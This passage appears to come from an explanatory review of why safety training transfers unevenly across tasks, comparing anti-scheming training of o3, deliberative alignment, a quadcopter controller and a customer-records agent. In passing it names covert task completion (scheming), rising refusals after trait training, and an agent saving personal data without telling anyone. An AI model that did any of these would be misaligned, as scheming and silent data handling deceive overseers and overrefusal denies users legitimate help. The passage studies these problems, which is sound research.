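Slutzky and colleagues tested what looks like the mildest shift, since their agents stayed in the same environment under the same requirements, but they found the worst transfer. Model size probably explains some of this, because o3 had learned a great deal about honesty, rules and workplaces before its anti-scheming training, while the small network flying a quadcopter had learned only from its training flights.

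Another possible reason follows from their own theory. In the anti-scheming tasks, the right response hardly depended on the task, since the model should always decline to do the job covertly and report the problem. A rule that gives the same response to every task has a Lipschitz constant of zero, which makes it the easiest kind to extend to new tasks. By contrast, a safe flight path depends on the target, and a safe way to enter a customer's details depends on the details. On this view, the theorem and the anti-scheming result are compatible, because refraining from something transfers easily to new tasks, while a model has to learn how to do each job safely.

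The rise in refusals after trait training fits this account, but the gains on requests that neither model refused fit it less well. Good advice about a firmware update depends on the details of the case, and the trait model got better at giving it. This may be because the model already understood firmware and medicine, and the training only had to make it use that knowledge more carefully.

The agents also learned from different information. Llama saw what the safe teacher did but not the requirements the teacher was following, so it had to infer them from examples. In deliberative alignment, the training examples included reasoning that quoted the rules, and the model learned to recall them. Slutzky and colleagues suggest that agents could learn to represent tasks and safety requirements in a way that makes the link between them simpler, and a written rule that the agent applies afresh to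 each task may be one way to do this. They did not test this. One test would be to train the customer-records agent on reasoning that cites the requirements, then count how often it saves personal information without telling anyone.
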